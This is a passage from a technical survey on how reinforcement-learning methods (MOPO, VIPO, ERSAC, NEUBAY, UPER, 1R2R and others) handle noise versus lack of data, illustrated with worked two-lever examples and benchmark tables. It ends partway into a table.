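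They also found that the successful penalties followed prediction error more closely than distance from the data. A penalty could be low far from the data if the model predicted well there. This is desirable for an agent that has to generalise, and it agrees with MOPO's theory, in which only the model's error matters.

### What a deterministic simulator can't show

Lu and colleagues justify using squared prediction error to measure model error by assuming that the dynamics are deterministic. In a random environment, squared error also includes the variance of the outcome, so a test based on it would give a penalty credit for measuring noise.

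For example, suppose a model predicts the noisy lever's average payout to within 0.05, while its prediction for an unfamiliar lever with a fixed payout is off by 2. The average squared error is about 25 for the noisy lever, almost all of it from noise, and 4 for the unfamiliar one. MOPO's penalty would rank the noisy lever as more dangerous, and the squared errors would appear to confirm that ranking, even though the model's estimate of the average payout is much worse for the unfamiliar lever.

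Scores on deterministic tasks also can't show whether an agent avoids noise, because there is no noise to avoid. MOPO and MOReL could have equal scores on every such task and still choose different levers. A fair test needs a noisy action that is better on average, and enough records of that action to leave little epistemic uncertainty about it. It should also compare predicted averages with true averages, which a simulator can estimate by repeating the same action many times.

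### Different readings of the same number

Later papers disagree about what MOPO's penalty measures. Lu and colleagues call it "max aleatoric", a measure of noise. *NeoRL*, a 2021 benchmark paper, says it encourages the agent to visit states that the models are certain about, which makes it a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the variance of the predicted next state. They note that this variance may come from randomness in the system or from the errors of a model trained on deterministic data.

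The next state can also be very uncertain without affecting the value. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two distant rooms, both worth 4. MOPO penalises the action heavily because the predicted positions are far apart. MOBILE, a method from 2023, applies its penalty to the value target instead. As Akgül and colleagues formulate it, MOBILE draws several next states from the model and subtracts the variance of the resulting targets. That variance is zero for the two equal rooms. But if the rooms are worth 10 and 0, it is 25 (ignoring discounting) no matter how many records the log contains, so this penalty doesn't fade with more data either.

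The way Akgül and colleagues state a guarantee from Jin and colleagues helps explain how noise enters the penalty. Akgül and colleagues say the penalty must cover the gap between the average target and a target computed from one sampled next state. For rooms worth 10 and 0, that gap is always 5. In the version that Jin and colleagues prove, the penalty only has to cover the error in an average estimated from the whole log, and that error shrinks as the log grows.

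MOMBO replaces MOBILE's random draws with a calculation. It passes the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the critic layer by layer, which takes two passes instead of ten samples. On standard benchmarks, it reached similar final scores and trained faster. The calculation gives a steadier estimate of the target's spread but doesn't separate out the part that comes from noise.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*, interpreted MOPO's penalty as covering both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and tested whether it responds to a loss of data. They picked 1,000 random transitions from a dataset of about 300,000 for the Walker2d robot and found roughly 50,000 recorded transitions with similar states and actions. They deleted between 0% and 100% of these similar transitions, retrained the models, and measured the penalty at the 1,000 chosen transitions. The penalty barely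 changed, though it should have grown as data was removed if it measured ignorance well.

This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.78 that Lu and colleagues found. A correlation across transitions can be high because some transitions are always hard to predict, for instance when a foot hits the ground. Deleting data changes how much the model knows about the same transitions. A penalty that tracks difficulty can therefore correlate well across transitions without responding to the deletion.

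### Trials in random environments

In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) report some of the few results for MOPO on stochastic tasks. Their benchmark includes an industrial control problem modelled on systems such as gas turbines, and CityLearn, in which an agent manages energy storage in buildings. They describe both as highly stochastic. A third task, FinRL, simulates trading in 30 stocks.

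The baseline for each method was behaviour cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions. MOPO scored lower than behaviour cloning on eight of the nine industrial datasets and all nine CityLearn datasets, but higher on five of the six FinRL datasets. A simpler model-based method with no uncertainty penalty beat MOPO on every industrial dataset.

We would expect that pattern if the penalty discouraged useful but noisy actions. However, MOPO also did worse than behaviour cloning on 17 of 18 datasets for the Hopper and Walker2d robots, whose physics is deterministic. The simpler method beat it on eight of the nine Hopper datasets. The two methods also use different algorithms to improve the policy. Qin and colleagues attribute MOPO's weak results partly to its sensitivity to λ and to the length of the imagined runs, and partly to data with little variety. Noise may have contributed, but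 their experiments can't isolate its effect. Training MOPO on the same task at different noise levels, with average outcomes held fixed, would isolate it.

### VIPO: checking the model against values

Chen, Yan and colleagues propose VIPO, a method named for its penalty on inconsistent value functions. The penalty is a term in the loss that trains the environment model, not a deduction from the agent's rewards.

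VIPO estimates the value of the policy that collected the data in two ways. One estimate, V_d, comes directly from recorded rewards and next states. The other, V_m, uses rewards and next states that the model predicts. If the model is accurate, the two should agree. The training loss is therefore the usual one for fitting a bell curve, plus a multiple of

the average of (V_d − V_m)² over starting states.

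Noise alone doesn't create an inconsistency once there is enough data, because both quantities are averages. On the noisy lever, V_d and V_m both approach 5. The extra term also doesn't measure whether the model has the right spread, since a model that predicts a payout of exactly 5 every time would satisfy it. The model has to learn the spread from the usual loss. When the log is small, V_d has sampling error that can pull a correct model away from the truth. Chen, Yan and colleagues include this sampling error in their error bound and show that it vanishes as the log grows.

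Existing algorithms scored higher with the better model and no other changes. On 12 D4RL datasets, the average score rose from 70.3 to 74.4 for MOPO and from 80.0 to 83.6 for MOBILE. On nine NeoRL datasets, it rose from 60.7 to 73.3 for MOBILE. Prediction error on held-out data fell by about 30%. In the deletion experiment, the largest predicted standard deviation of VIPO's models did grow as data was deleted, although the formula was the same as MOPO's.

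All of these tests used simulated robots, and they used the NeoRL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, not those for the random tasks. An agent that combines VIPO's model with MOPO's penalty would still subtract the predicted standard deviation, which stays at 5 for the noisy lever however accurate the model becomes.

### Uncertainty sets over values

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses critics without an environment model. Its method, ERSAC, generalises SAC-N, which takes the lowest of many critics' predictions for each action. ERSAC instead defines a set of plausible combinations of values for all the actions in a state, and scores a policy by its average value under the worst combination.

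The shape of the set determines how pessimistic the score is. Suppose one critic values two actions at 6 and 2, another values them at 2 and 6, and the policy takes each action half the time. SAC-N corresponds to a box that allows every combination of the critics' values, including 2 for both actions, which neither critic predicts, so the policy scores 2. The convex hull contains only the critics' predictions and mixtures of them, so the policy scores 4.

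A third shape, the ellipsoid, uses the critics' means and the correlations between their errors. Its worst case is

average value of the policy − Υ × (standard deviation of that value across critics),

where Υ (upsilon) sets the size of the ellipsoid, for instance to cover 90% of the critics. If the policy always takes the same action, this is an ordinary lower confidence bound. ERSAC therefore removes some unnecessary pessimism about policies that mix actions, but whether its penalty measures ignorance still depends on why the critics disagree.

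The paper says that ensembles often conflate the two kinds of uncertainty, but its ensemble version does not estimate noise separately. All critics train toward the same target, and according to a footnote, without further measures the loss is lowest when every critic predicts the same value. Any remaining disagreement can then depend on when training stops as well as on the data.

Another version replaces the ensemble with an epinet, a small add-on network that turns random vectors into varied predictions. Training adds artificial noise to each record, with a fixed size σ̄ but a different draw for each random vector. Ignoring the epinet's prior and the limits on its weights, the predictions for a lever with n records then have a standard deviation of about σ̄/√n. Like a penalty based only on counts, this spread shrinks with more data and doesn't steer the agent away from noisy levers.

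### Logs from cautious and reckless operators

The same paper introduces a benchmark in which the designer controls the data-collecting policy's attitude to risk. That policy values actions by an expectile, a kind of average that gives different weights to outcomes above and below it. At the risk-averse setting, 0.9 in the paper's convention, lower outcomes count nine times as much as higher ones, so the noisy lever's value is 1 instead of 5. At the risk-seeking setting, 0.1, the lever's value is 9.

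A risk-averse operator would therefore pull the safe lever, worth 4. The benchmark makes the collecting policy act at random 10% of the time, so with two levers, about 5% of the records, or 50 in a log of 1,000, would show the noisy one. A risk-neutral operator's log of the same size would contain about 950 such records. In the paper's machine replacement task, the risk-averse policy starts replacing machines at the sixth of ten stages of wear, the risk-neutral policy at the seventh, and the risk-seeking policy at the ninth, so the risk-averse policy's log contains little data on running a worn machine.

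Each result below is an average over the three attitudes to risk. A score of 100 matches the optimal policy in the first two tasks and a risk-neutral reference policy in the others.

| Task | Size of the log | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid covering 90% of critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 records per state | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Machine replacement | 1,000 records per state | 97 | 97 | 97 |
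| RiverSwim | 10 records per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim | 1,000 records per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 1,000 records | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole | 100,000 records | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The new sets helped most with small logs, especially on LunarLander. The epinet version did about as well as the ensemble there and needed much less computation. It also ranked among the top three methods in each of five Atari games.

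The first two tasks have random transitions. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim against an unpredictable current toward a large one. Even SAC-N came close to the optimum in both tasks once the log was large, so its pessimism did not cause a lasting preference for the steadier option. This is the most direct evidence among these methods that a penalty based on disagreement between critics can fade in a random environment. But the benchmark varies only the size of the log and the risk attitude of the policy that generated it. The noise in each task stays the same, so the results don't show how much more data a noisier environment would require, or whether ERSAC separates noise from ignorance better than SAC-N does.

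### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learning should penalise epistemic uncertainty. Their Bayesian agent treats the environment as unknown, trains on many plausible versions of it, and maximises its average return over them. It has a memory, so after deployment it can work out which version it is in and adjust.

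Suppose an agent will make 100 pulls and the log covers only the safe lever, worth 4 per pull. Another lever always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Its expected payout is 3, so an agent that can't adapt should ignore it even without a penalty, and collect 400. An agent with a memory can try it once and then stick with whichever lever pays more. It collects 600 if the new lever pays 6 and 396 if it pays 0, for an average of 498.

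Ni and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random payouts. Their log covered only one lever, which paid 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Disagreement within an ensemble was about ten times as large for the unseen lever as for the recorded one. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the agent always chose the recorded lever. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the unseen lever was bad, because it used some pulls to test that lever, and much better when the unseen lever was good. The experiment shows that penalising ignorance can make an agent miss a better option. It doesn't test a penalty on noise, because the ensemble measured disagreement about average payouts.

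In larger environments, removing the penalty brings back overestimation. The NEUBAY algorithm reduces it by simulating much longer runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. The training target for a run of H steps adds H predicted rewards to γᴴ times the estimated value of the last state. If that estimate is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the target is 9.5 too high after a run of 5 steps, but only 0.8 too high after 256.

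Model errors build up over long runs, so NEUBAY still needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It trains 100 models and stops a run when the disagreement among their mean predictions exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It then uses the estimated value at the stopping point and continues learning, whereas MOReL treats its stopping point as a bad outcome. With enough data on a random transition, the models' mean predictions converge, so noise alone should not cut runs short.

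NEUBAY achieved the best average score to date on seven of 33 datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. It averaged less overall than the strongest pessimistic methods, scoring 80.1 against VIPO's 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method on antmaze. It did relatively well when the data came from poor policies or covered a moderate range of behaviour, and worse when coverage was narrow.

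Ni and colleagues also put a penalty back into NEUBAY, subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement relative to its average in the dataset. Adroit is a set of tasks for a robotic hand. The last two columns omit tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Multiple subtracted | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | Antmaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
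| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Large penalties lowered the averages in every group, but some individual tasks improved greatly. On Hopper with medium-quality data, for example, the score rose from 54 to 106. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been tuned for that version on each dataset by testing in the true environment.

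Apart from the two-lever experiment, all of NEUBAY's tests used simulated robots. In a noisier environment, an agent would need more trials after deployment to tell a good unfamiliar action from a bad one, which would reduce the advantage of adapting.

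## How noise shapes the data an agent collects and replays

Offline methods learn from a fixed log that an agent or a person collected earlier. Noise affects which actions the collector keeps trying, and so how much can be learned about them from the log. Even an agent that subtracts no penalty from its value estimates can come to avoid a noisy action, because after a run of bad luck it stops gathering the data that would correct its estimate.

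### One unlucky run

Suppose an agent pulls each lever once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher observed average. The safe lever always pays 4. Half the time, the noisy lever's first payout is 0, and the agent never tries it again. If the first payout is 10, a later run of zeros can still bring its average below 4, and the agent then abandons it for good. Overall, the agent has a 75% chance of settling permanently on the safe lever, even though it is the worse one.

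The agent corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it stops pulling the levers it underrates. Compulsory pulls at the start help, but less than you would expect from the standard error. After 25 compulsory pulls, the noisy lever's average has an 11% chance of being below 4, but a 27% chance of being below 4 then or at some later point. After 100 compulsory pulls, these chances are 2% and 4%.

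Pessimism makes this trap worse, even if the penalty should shrink as data accumulates. Suppose the agent subtracts one standard error from each lever's observed average, and the noisy lever's average is exactly 5 after 16 pulls. The noisy lever scores 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, so the agent switches to the safe lever. It collects no more data on the noisy lever, so the penalty stays at 1.25.

### The hot stove effect

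Researchers who study human learning call this pattern the hot stove effect, because someone who has been burned once may avoid the stove even when it is cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against risky and novel alternatives. People and organisations can therefore look risk-averse without disliking risk. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias but also makes learners more likely to stick with bad alternatives.

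A learner can underestimate an alternative even if it never stops sampling it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two samples of something whose true average is 0, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of −1 shrinks to −0.67 on average, while an initial average of +1 shrinks to 0.17 because ten new samples dilute it more than one does. If single outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the final estimate averages −0.71.

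In general, the bias is

−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k/2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation, k is the number of first samples, h and l are the larger and smaller numbers of later samples, and c is the threshold for taking more, measured from the true average. Take a lever whose payouts follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 5, and let the agent apply the same rule with a threshold of 4. Its final average will be 4.3 on average.

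Such a log contains few records of the noisy lever, and their average payout tends to be too low. A lower confidence bound computed from these records accounts for their small number but not for the bias, because the usual standard error assumes that the number of pulls didn't depend on the payouts.

Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who gives small samples less weight. This removes the bias when averaged over everything the learner might face, but most learners still end up with beliefs that are too low. If true averages vary around 0 with a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 5, 58% of learners finish with a belief below 0. These negative beliefs rest on less data than the positive ones, so they stay closer to 0. The effect fades as samples accumulate. Denrell's evidence from people includes studies of why we underestimate how trustworthy others are and of how executives'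 experience affects their financial risk-taking.

### Occasional random actions

A common safeguard is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest average payout so far. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that this rule can still produce risk aversion. They assume that ε shrinks toward zero slowly enough that random actions never stop entirely. If one action has a constant payout and another has noisy payouts distributed symmetrically around the same average, the probability of choosing the constant action approaches 1.

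Their proof tracks the running total of the noisy action's rewards, measured relative to the constant reward. While the total is positive, the agent keeps choosing the noisy action, so the total changes at almost every step. Once the total is negative, it changes only when the agent picks the noisy action at random. The total is therefore negative nearly all the time.

If the noisy action is better on average, the agent eventually learns this, but it may take extremely long. In their simulations, Haupt and Narayanan set ε to 1/t at step t. With two actions, an agent that has abandoned one of them then tries it at random only about seven times in the first million steps. When the noisy action was worth 0.1 more than the constant one, the simulated agent still avoided it for a long time. One of their concerns is that a lending algorithm of this kind could keep rejecting applicants from a group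 whose repayments are more variable, even if the group repays more on average.

They propose two corrections. The first divides each payout by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. With enough exploration, this makes the agent neutral again between two equally good actions, but it failed in a simulation with three equally good actions. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to get an unbiased estimate, made the agent prefer noise. The second correction adds a bonus that grows slowly with time and shrinks as the agent chooses the action more often. If the bonus is large enough, this works for any number of equally good actions.

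### Boring areas

An agent with a constant step size is more vulnerable because its estimates never converge, so it can abandon a good policy even when fully trained. For example, if the step size is 0.1 and the agent correctly values the noisy lever at 5, three rewards of zero in a row lower the estimate to about 3.6.

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "boring areas trap". A boring area is a set of states or actions whose rewards are low and vary little. To leave it, the agent needs a "complementary error", a run of bad luck there that pushes the area's estimated value below that of the alternative. Such runs are rare when rewards hardly vary. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, applies the idea to whole policies and calls it the "boring policy trap".

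In the main experiment, 100 Q-learning agents began by preferring a lever that paid 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, to a lever that always paid 0. All of them eventually switched to the second lever and stayed there. In a milder case, the worse lever had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the better one of 7. One agent got stuck on the worse lever at episode 40 and returned to the better one at episode 320. When Vivanti and colleagues varied the noise, every agent chose the better lever if both were about equally noisy, but most chose the worse one if the better lever was much noisier.

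The main result doesn't follow from the update rule printed in the papers, which adds 0.95 times the higher of the two estimates to each reward. Under that rule, every pull of a lever that gives no reward lowers its estimate by 0.25%, so the agent would soon return to the better lever, whose estimate should stay near 20. The reported behaviour fits an update toward the immediate reward alone, where the better lever's estimate varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 and eventually drops below 0. That simpler learner does get stuck on the lever that gives no reward, but a permanent trap is harder to produce when values include future rewards.

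The proposed remedy adds noise to the rewards in boring areas until they vary as much as rewards in the most variable areas. The added noise averages zero, so it doesn't change any expected value. It does make the safe lever's estimate fluctuate, so the estimate sometimes falls below 4 and the agent tries the other lever again. With this change, most agents ended up on the better lever. However, the noise slows learning. One pull would otherwise reveal the safe lever's value exactly, but after adding noise with a standard deviation of 5, the agent needs 100 pulls for a standard error of 0.5. Averaging more payouts or continuing to explore, instead of adding noise, would avoid this slowdown.

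Vivanti and colleagues took the idea from experiments by Gureckis and Love, in which a little added noise improved people's choices but a lot worsened them. Vivanti's group also tested the idea on a DQN agent in a driving simulator. The agent drove for longer with the targeted noise than without it, while adding equal noise everywhere shortened its drives. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single comparison, scored by the longest of the last 20 drives.

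Both papers describe a second problem, the "manipulative consultant". A value network has a lower training loss when the agent sticks to predictable actions, so the loss can fall while the policy gets worse, which is a good reason not to judge an agent by its loss. The papers further suggest that training pushes the network to recommend predictable actions. Their bandit experiments couldn't test this because the agents had no network. Ordinary training also adjusts predictions to fit the records it is given, with no term that favours easier records.

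### When noise attracts the agent

An agent can also favor noisy actions, as when its exploration bonus is proportional to the spread of returns. This can happen even when the agent also accounts for epistemic uncertainty. Nikolov and colleagues point out that two earlier methods, which draw random values reflecting both kinds of uncertainty, still tend to choose noisier actions and can learn more slowly as a result.

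The best-known example is the noisy-television problem, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* credits to Burda and colleagues (2018). Suppose an agent explores a building and earns a bonus for every observation it predicts badly. The bonus soon disappears in the corridors as they become predictable, but a television showing random pictures remains unpredictable, so the agent stays in front of it. If the screen shows 0 or 10 with equal probability, the best prediction is 5 and the squared error is always 25. A bonus for disagreement among several predictors would fade, because they would all learn to predict 5.

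### Information-directed sampling

An agent can use the noise estimate to avoid wasting samples on actions that teach it little. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandits in 2014, weighs the likely cost of an action against what the agent would learn from it. Nikolov and colleagues adapted it to deep reinforcement learning. At each step, their agent

1. computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of ten critics' predictions for each action,
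2. estimates each action's regret, the average return lost by not taking the best action, as Δ(a) = max over a′ of [μ(a′) + λσ(a′)] − [μ(a) − λσ(a)],
3. estimates the noise variance ρ² from a learned return distribution,
4. computes the information gain I(a) = log(1 + σ²/ρ²),
5. takes the action with the smallest Δ²/I.

The regret estimate is deliberately high. It compares the highest plausible value of any action with the lowest plausible value of this one, and λ sets the width of the plausible range.

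Suppose the agent values a steady lever at 4 and a noisy one at 5. The noise variances are 1 and 25, σ is 1 for both, and λ is 1. The steady lever has an estimated regret of 6 − 3 = 3 and a gain of log 2 = 0.69, so its ratio of squared regret to gain is 9/0.69 = 13. The noisy lever has a smaller regret, 2, but a gain of only 0.039, so its ratio is 102. The agent pulls the steady lever first because its ratio is lower. As the agent learns that lever's value, the gain from pulling it again shrinks and its ratio rises. After about 20 pulls the ratio exceeds 102 and the agent starts trying the noisy lever, so in this example the noise only delays the better choice.

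The delay can become permanent if bad luck has lowered the noisy lever's estimate to 3 and λ is small. With λ = 2, the lever could plausibly be worth as much as 3 + 2 = 5, so ignoring it still risks a loss, and the agent eventually tries it again. Nikolov and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on Atari. That setting caps the noisy lever's plausible value at 3.1, so the agent treats the steady lever as certainly better. The steady lever's regret and gain then shrink together, and its ratio settles at 4λ²ρ² = 0.04, against about 31 for the noisy lever, so in this example the agent never tries the noisy lever again. The method's theoretical guarantees assume ranges that contain the true value with high probability, and such a small λ may not provide them.

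The Atari agent also rescales its noise estimates by dividing each action's return variance by the average variance over all actions in the same state. If all the actions in a state are equally noisy, each gets a noise of 1, whether their standard deviation is 5 or 0.5. The rescaling preserves which actions in a state are noisier but removes the difference between high-noise and low-noise states. A floor of 0.25 keeps the information gain from becoming very large for an action with almost no noise.

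The table gives human-normalised scores on 55 Atari games after 200 million frames, using each agent's best evaluation during training. IQN is a distributional agent with a risk-sensitive policy.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 553% | 139% |
| Information-directed, constant noise | 757% | 187% |
| C51 | 721% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 888% | 193% |
| IQN | 1,048% | 218% |
| Information-directed, noise learned with C51 | 1,058% | 253% |

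The first two agents have the same network but different exploration rules (and different optimisers), so the new rule probably accounts for much of the gain. Learning the noise raised the median from 187% to 253%. The layers that process the screen did not train on the distributional loss, so better features are a less likely explanation for this improvement. But the Atari emulator is deterministic, and much of C51's learned spread may come from the agent's changing policy and from rounding. Dividing by this spread was useful, but the spread may not have measured noise in the games.

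### Replay that favours large errors

Noise also affects which stored records an agent learns from. In experience replay, an agent saves its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Prioritised replay, introduced by Schaul and colleagues, picks records more often if their last temporal-difference error was large, so that training concentrates on poor predictions. But these errors also include noise in the target.

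An agent that correctly values the noisy lever at 5 still has an error of 5 on every payout, because the lever pays either 0 or 10. If the same agent values the safe lever at 3, its error on that lever is only 1, but training can remove that error and not the noisy lever's. If the agent replays records with probability proportional to their error, it replays a noisy record five times as often as a safe one. Prioritised replay can reweight its updates to keep the values unbiased, but the extra training on the noisy lever is still wasted.

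*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* proposes a different priority, known as UPER:

priority = ½ log(1 + (D + E)/A).

A is the noise term and E is the ignorance term in the variance decomposition of Clements and colleagues. D is the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the training target, the term that detects errors all the networks share. The logarithm comes from a simple Bayesian model with normal distributions, where it measures how much one observation reduces the entropy of the agent's belief about an average.

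The distance term brings some noise back in because the target is a noisy sample. Suppose the networks agree and have learned the right spread for the noisy lever. If their estimate of 5 is exactly right, D is 25 for each payout and A is 25, so the priority is ½ log 2 = 0.35. If the estimate is off by 1, the average priority is still 0.35, whereas the same error for a steadier lever that pays 3.9 or 4.1 raises the priority from 0.35 to about 2.3. UPER therefore stops favouring the noisiest records, but it barely responds to moderate errors in noisy states. The paper's supplement expands the squared error into the true error plus the variances of the target and the predictions, and the method subtracts only one of these variances.

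### Tests of uncertainty-prioritised replay

The paper's first test is a bandit with five levers whose payouts all average 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. The buffer holds one record per lever, and each time the agent samples a record, a new payout replaces it. When prioritising by temporal-difference error, the agent sampled the noisiest lever too often, and its estimates were less accurate on average across the levers than with UPER. UPER did almost as well as prioritising by the true error, which a real agent can't know. Prioritising rarely sampled levers gave results between those of UPER and temporal-difference error.

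This experiment is closer to data collection than to replay because every sample brings a new payout. The result also depends on the learning rule. Extra samples of the noisy levers would help an agent that averaged its payouts, since it would minimise its total squared error by sampling each lever in proportion to its standard deviation. They help these agents less, because their step size shrank on a fixed schedule regardless of how often they had sampled a lever.

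The second test is a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end. Prioritised replay concentrated on the noisy squares, while UPER replayed later parts of the route more often and learned faster. Epistemic uncertainty was estimated from visit counts, so this test doesn't check the ensemble formula.

On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, an ensemble of ten QR-DQN heads with UPER had a higher median score throughout training than QR-DQN or ordinary prioritised replay. It also beat otherwise identical ensembles that prioritised by temporal-difference error, by D + E alone, or not at all. The comparison with D + E supports dividing by noise. However, the researchers tuned UPER's settings on five games but kept the published settings for the older methods. Two of those five, Asterix and Chopper Command, are among the games they single out for UPER's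 largest gains. In a smaller test with C51 on five games where prioritised replay was known to help little, UPER did better on four and about equally well on the fifth.

### Do noisy states get enough data?

Both methods divide epistemic uncertainty by aleatoric uncertainty, even though a noisy action needs more samples to reach the same standard error. This division may leave noisy actions with too little data, depending on how the agent measures epistemic uncertainty. If the estimate matches the squared standard error, dividing it by the noise variance leaves 1/n, where n is the number of times the action has been sampled. The information gain is then the same for all actions sampled equally often.

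The supplement to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also considers the priority E²/(E + A). In the same Bayesian model, one more observation reduces the variance of the agent's belief by this amount. The table compares the two priorities for levers that the agent has pulled ten times each.

| | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, as a variance | 0.1 | 2.5 |
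| Information gain, ½ log(1 + E/A) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Reduction in variance, E²/(E + A) | 0.009 | 0.227 |

If one of two levers gives rewards with five times the standard deviation of the other's, an agent that chooses levers by information gain still pulls both equally often, so its estimate for the noisy lever has five times the standard error. An agent that chooses by reduction in variance pulls the noisy lever about five times as often as the other, which minimises the total squared error of the two estimates.

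An agent can explore noisy actions too little if its estimate of epistemic uncertainty doesn't grow with noise. The critics in the Atari agent of Nikolov and colleagues all train on the same data and differ mainly in their initial weights, so their disagreement mostly reflects how much data they have on each action. The agent divides this disagreement by noise, which makes a noisy action look less worth trying than a steady one with the same amount of data, although the noisy action's value is less certain. Generalisation can make up for some of this when the actions' values are related. In an example with a smooth function, Nikolov and colleagues show that an agent can learn about a high-noise point by sampling a quieter one nearby.

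Neglecting noisy records matters less in replay than in data collection. Replaying a stored payout adds no new information, so once the estimate matches the average in the buffer, only new pulls can reduce its standard error.

The way a collecting agent divides its pulls can affect what a pessimistic agent later learns from the log. Suppose the collector splits 24 pulls between the noisy lever and a steadier one, worth 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and that both observed averages equal the true means. With 12 pulls each, subtracting one standard error gives 3.6 for the noisy lever and 3.7 for the steadier one, so the later agent chooses the steadier lever, which is worse. With 20 pulls of the noisy lever and 4 of the steadier one, the scores are 3.9 and 3.5, so it chooses the noisy lever, which is better.

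## Whether an agent should avoid noise

The steadier lever in that log is the worse choice only if the agent is meant to maximise its average reward. An agent meant to limit bad outcomes may be right to prefer it, even with unlimited data. The designer has to choose the agent's goal, because it can't be inferred from the data.

### Conditional value at risk

Many risk-averse methods rank actions by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, for a chosen α. Half of the noisy lever's payouts are 0, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. The safe lever always pays 4, so its CVaR is 4 at every level. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 should therefore choose the safe lever. For an agent meant to maximise its average reward, that choice is an error and lowers the average by 1 per pull.

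When α is above 0.5, the worst fraction includes some payouts of 10, and the noisy lever's CVaR is 10(α − 0.5)/α. This equals 2.9 at α = 0.7, 4.4 at α = 0.9, and 5, the average payout, at α = 1. The agent prefers the noisy lever when α exceeds 5/6, so a mildly risk-averse agent makes the same choice as a risk-neutral one.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) also defines CVaR equivalently as the lowest average an adversary could produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities, if it can multiply each one by at most 1/α. At α = 0.9, the adversary can raise the chance of a 0 from 50% to 56%, which lowers the average from 5 to 4.4. Disliking noise therefore has the same effect on a score as distrusting the estimated probabilities, even though only the distrust should fade with more data.

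The designer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If the agent will pull one lever 16 times and only the total matters, the safe lever gives 64. The worst half of the noisy lever's totals averages 64.3, so an agent that considers only the worst half should still choose the noisy lever. But if the agent applies CVaR to each pull separately, it scores every pull of the noisy lever at 0 and chooses the safe one. Measuring risk over the whole episode is called static risk, and measuring it again at every step is called dynamic risk.

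### One penalty for both uncertainties

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that a policy should avoid the risk of a bad outcome whether that risk comes from a random environment or from an unreliable model. Their offline algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models on the log and lets the agent practise inside them. For each imagined action, the algorithm

1. draws ten possible next states from the ensemble's combined predictions,
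2. ranks them by their estimated values,
3. continues from a state drawn at random from the worst fraction α.

At α = 0.5 the agent uses the worst five of the ten states, and at α = 0.9 it discards only the best one. The ten states vary widely if the models disagree about an action's outcome or predict a lot of noise in it, so the agent learns to avoid both kinds of action.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task where the action is a number and the reward equals the next state. Ordinary value estimates favour 1, an action outside the recorded data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the highest average reward. With α = 0.1, the risk-averse values fall sharply outside the data, so the agent no longer chooses 1. But they also rank −0.35 above 0.4, because the results of 0.4 vary more. A risk-neutral agent should avoid 1 but still prefer 0.4 to −0.35.

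They also calculate the penalty for a simple case. Each model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A, which represents noise. The means of these curves vary between models with standard deviation σ_E, which represents ignorance. If the value changes linearly with the next state, with slope K, the value of a randomly drawn next state has variance K²(σ_A² + σ_E²), and

CVaR = average value − c(α) × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

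The multiplier c(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at its α quantile, divided by α. It is 0.195 at α = 0.9 and 0.80 at α = 0.5.

For the noisy lever, σ_A is 5 and K is 1. The table assumes that the models' disagreement matches the standard error and that the average estimate is correct.

| Records of the lever | Standard error | Combined standard deviation | Score at α = 0.9 | Score at α = 0.5 |
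|---|---|---|---|---|
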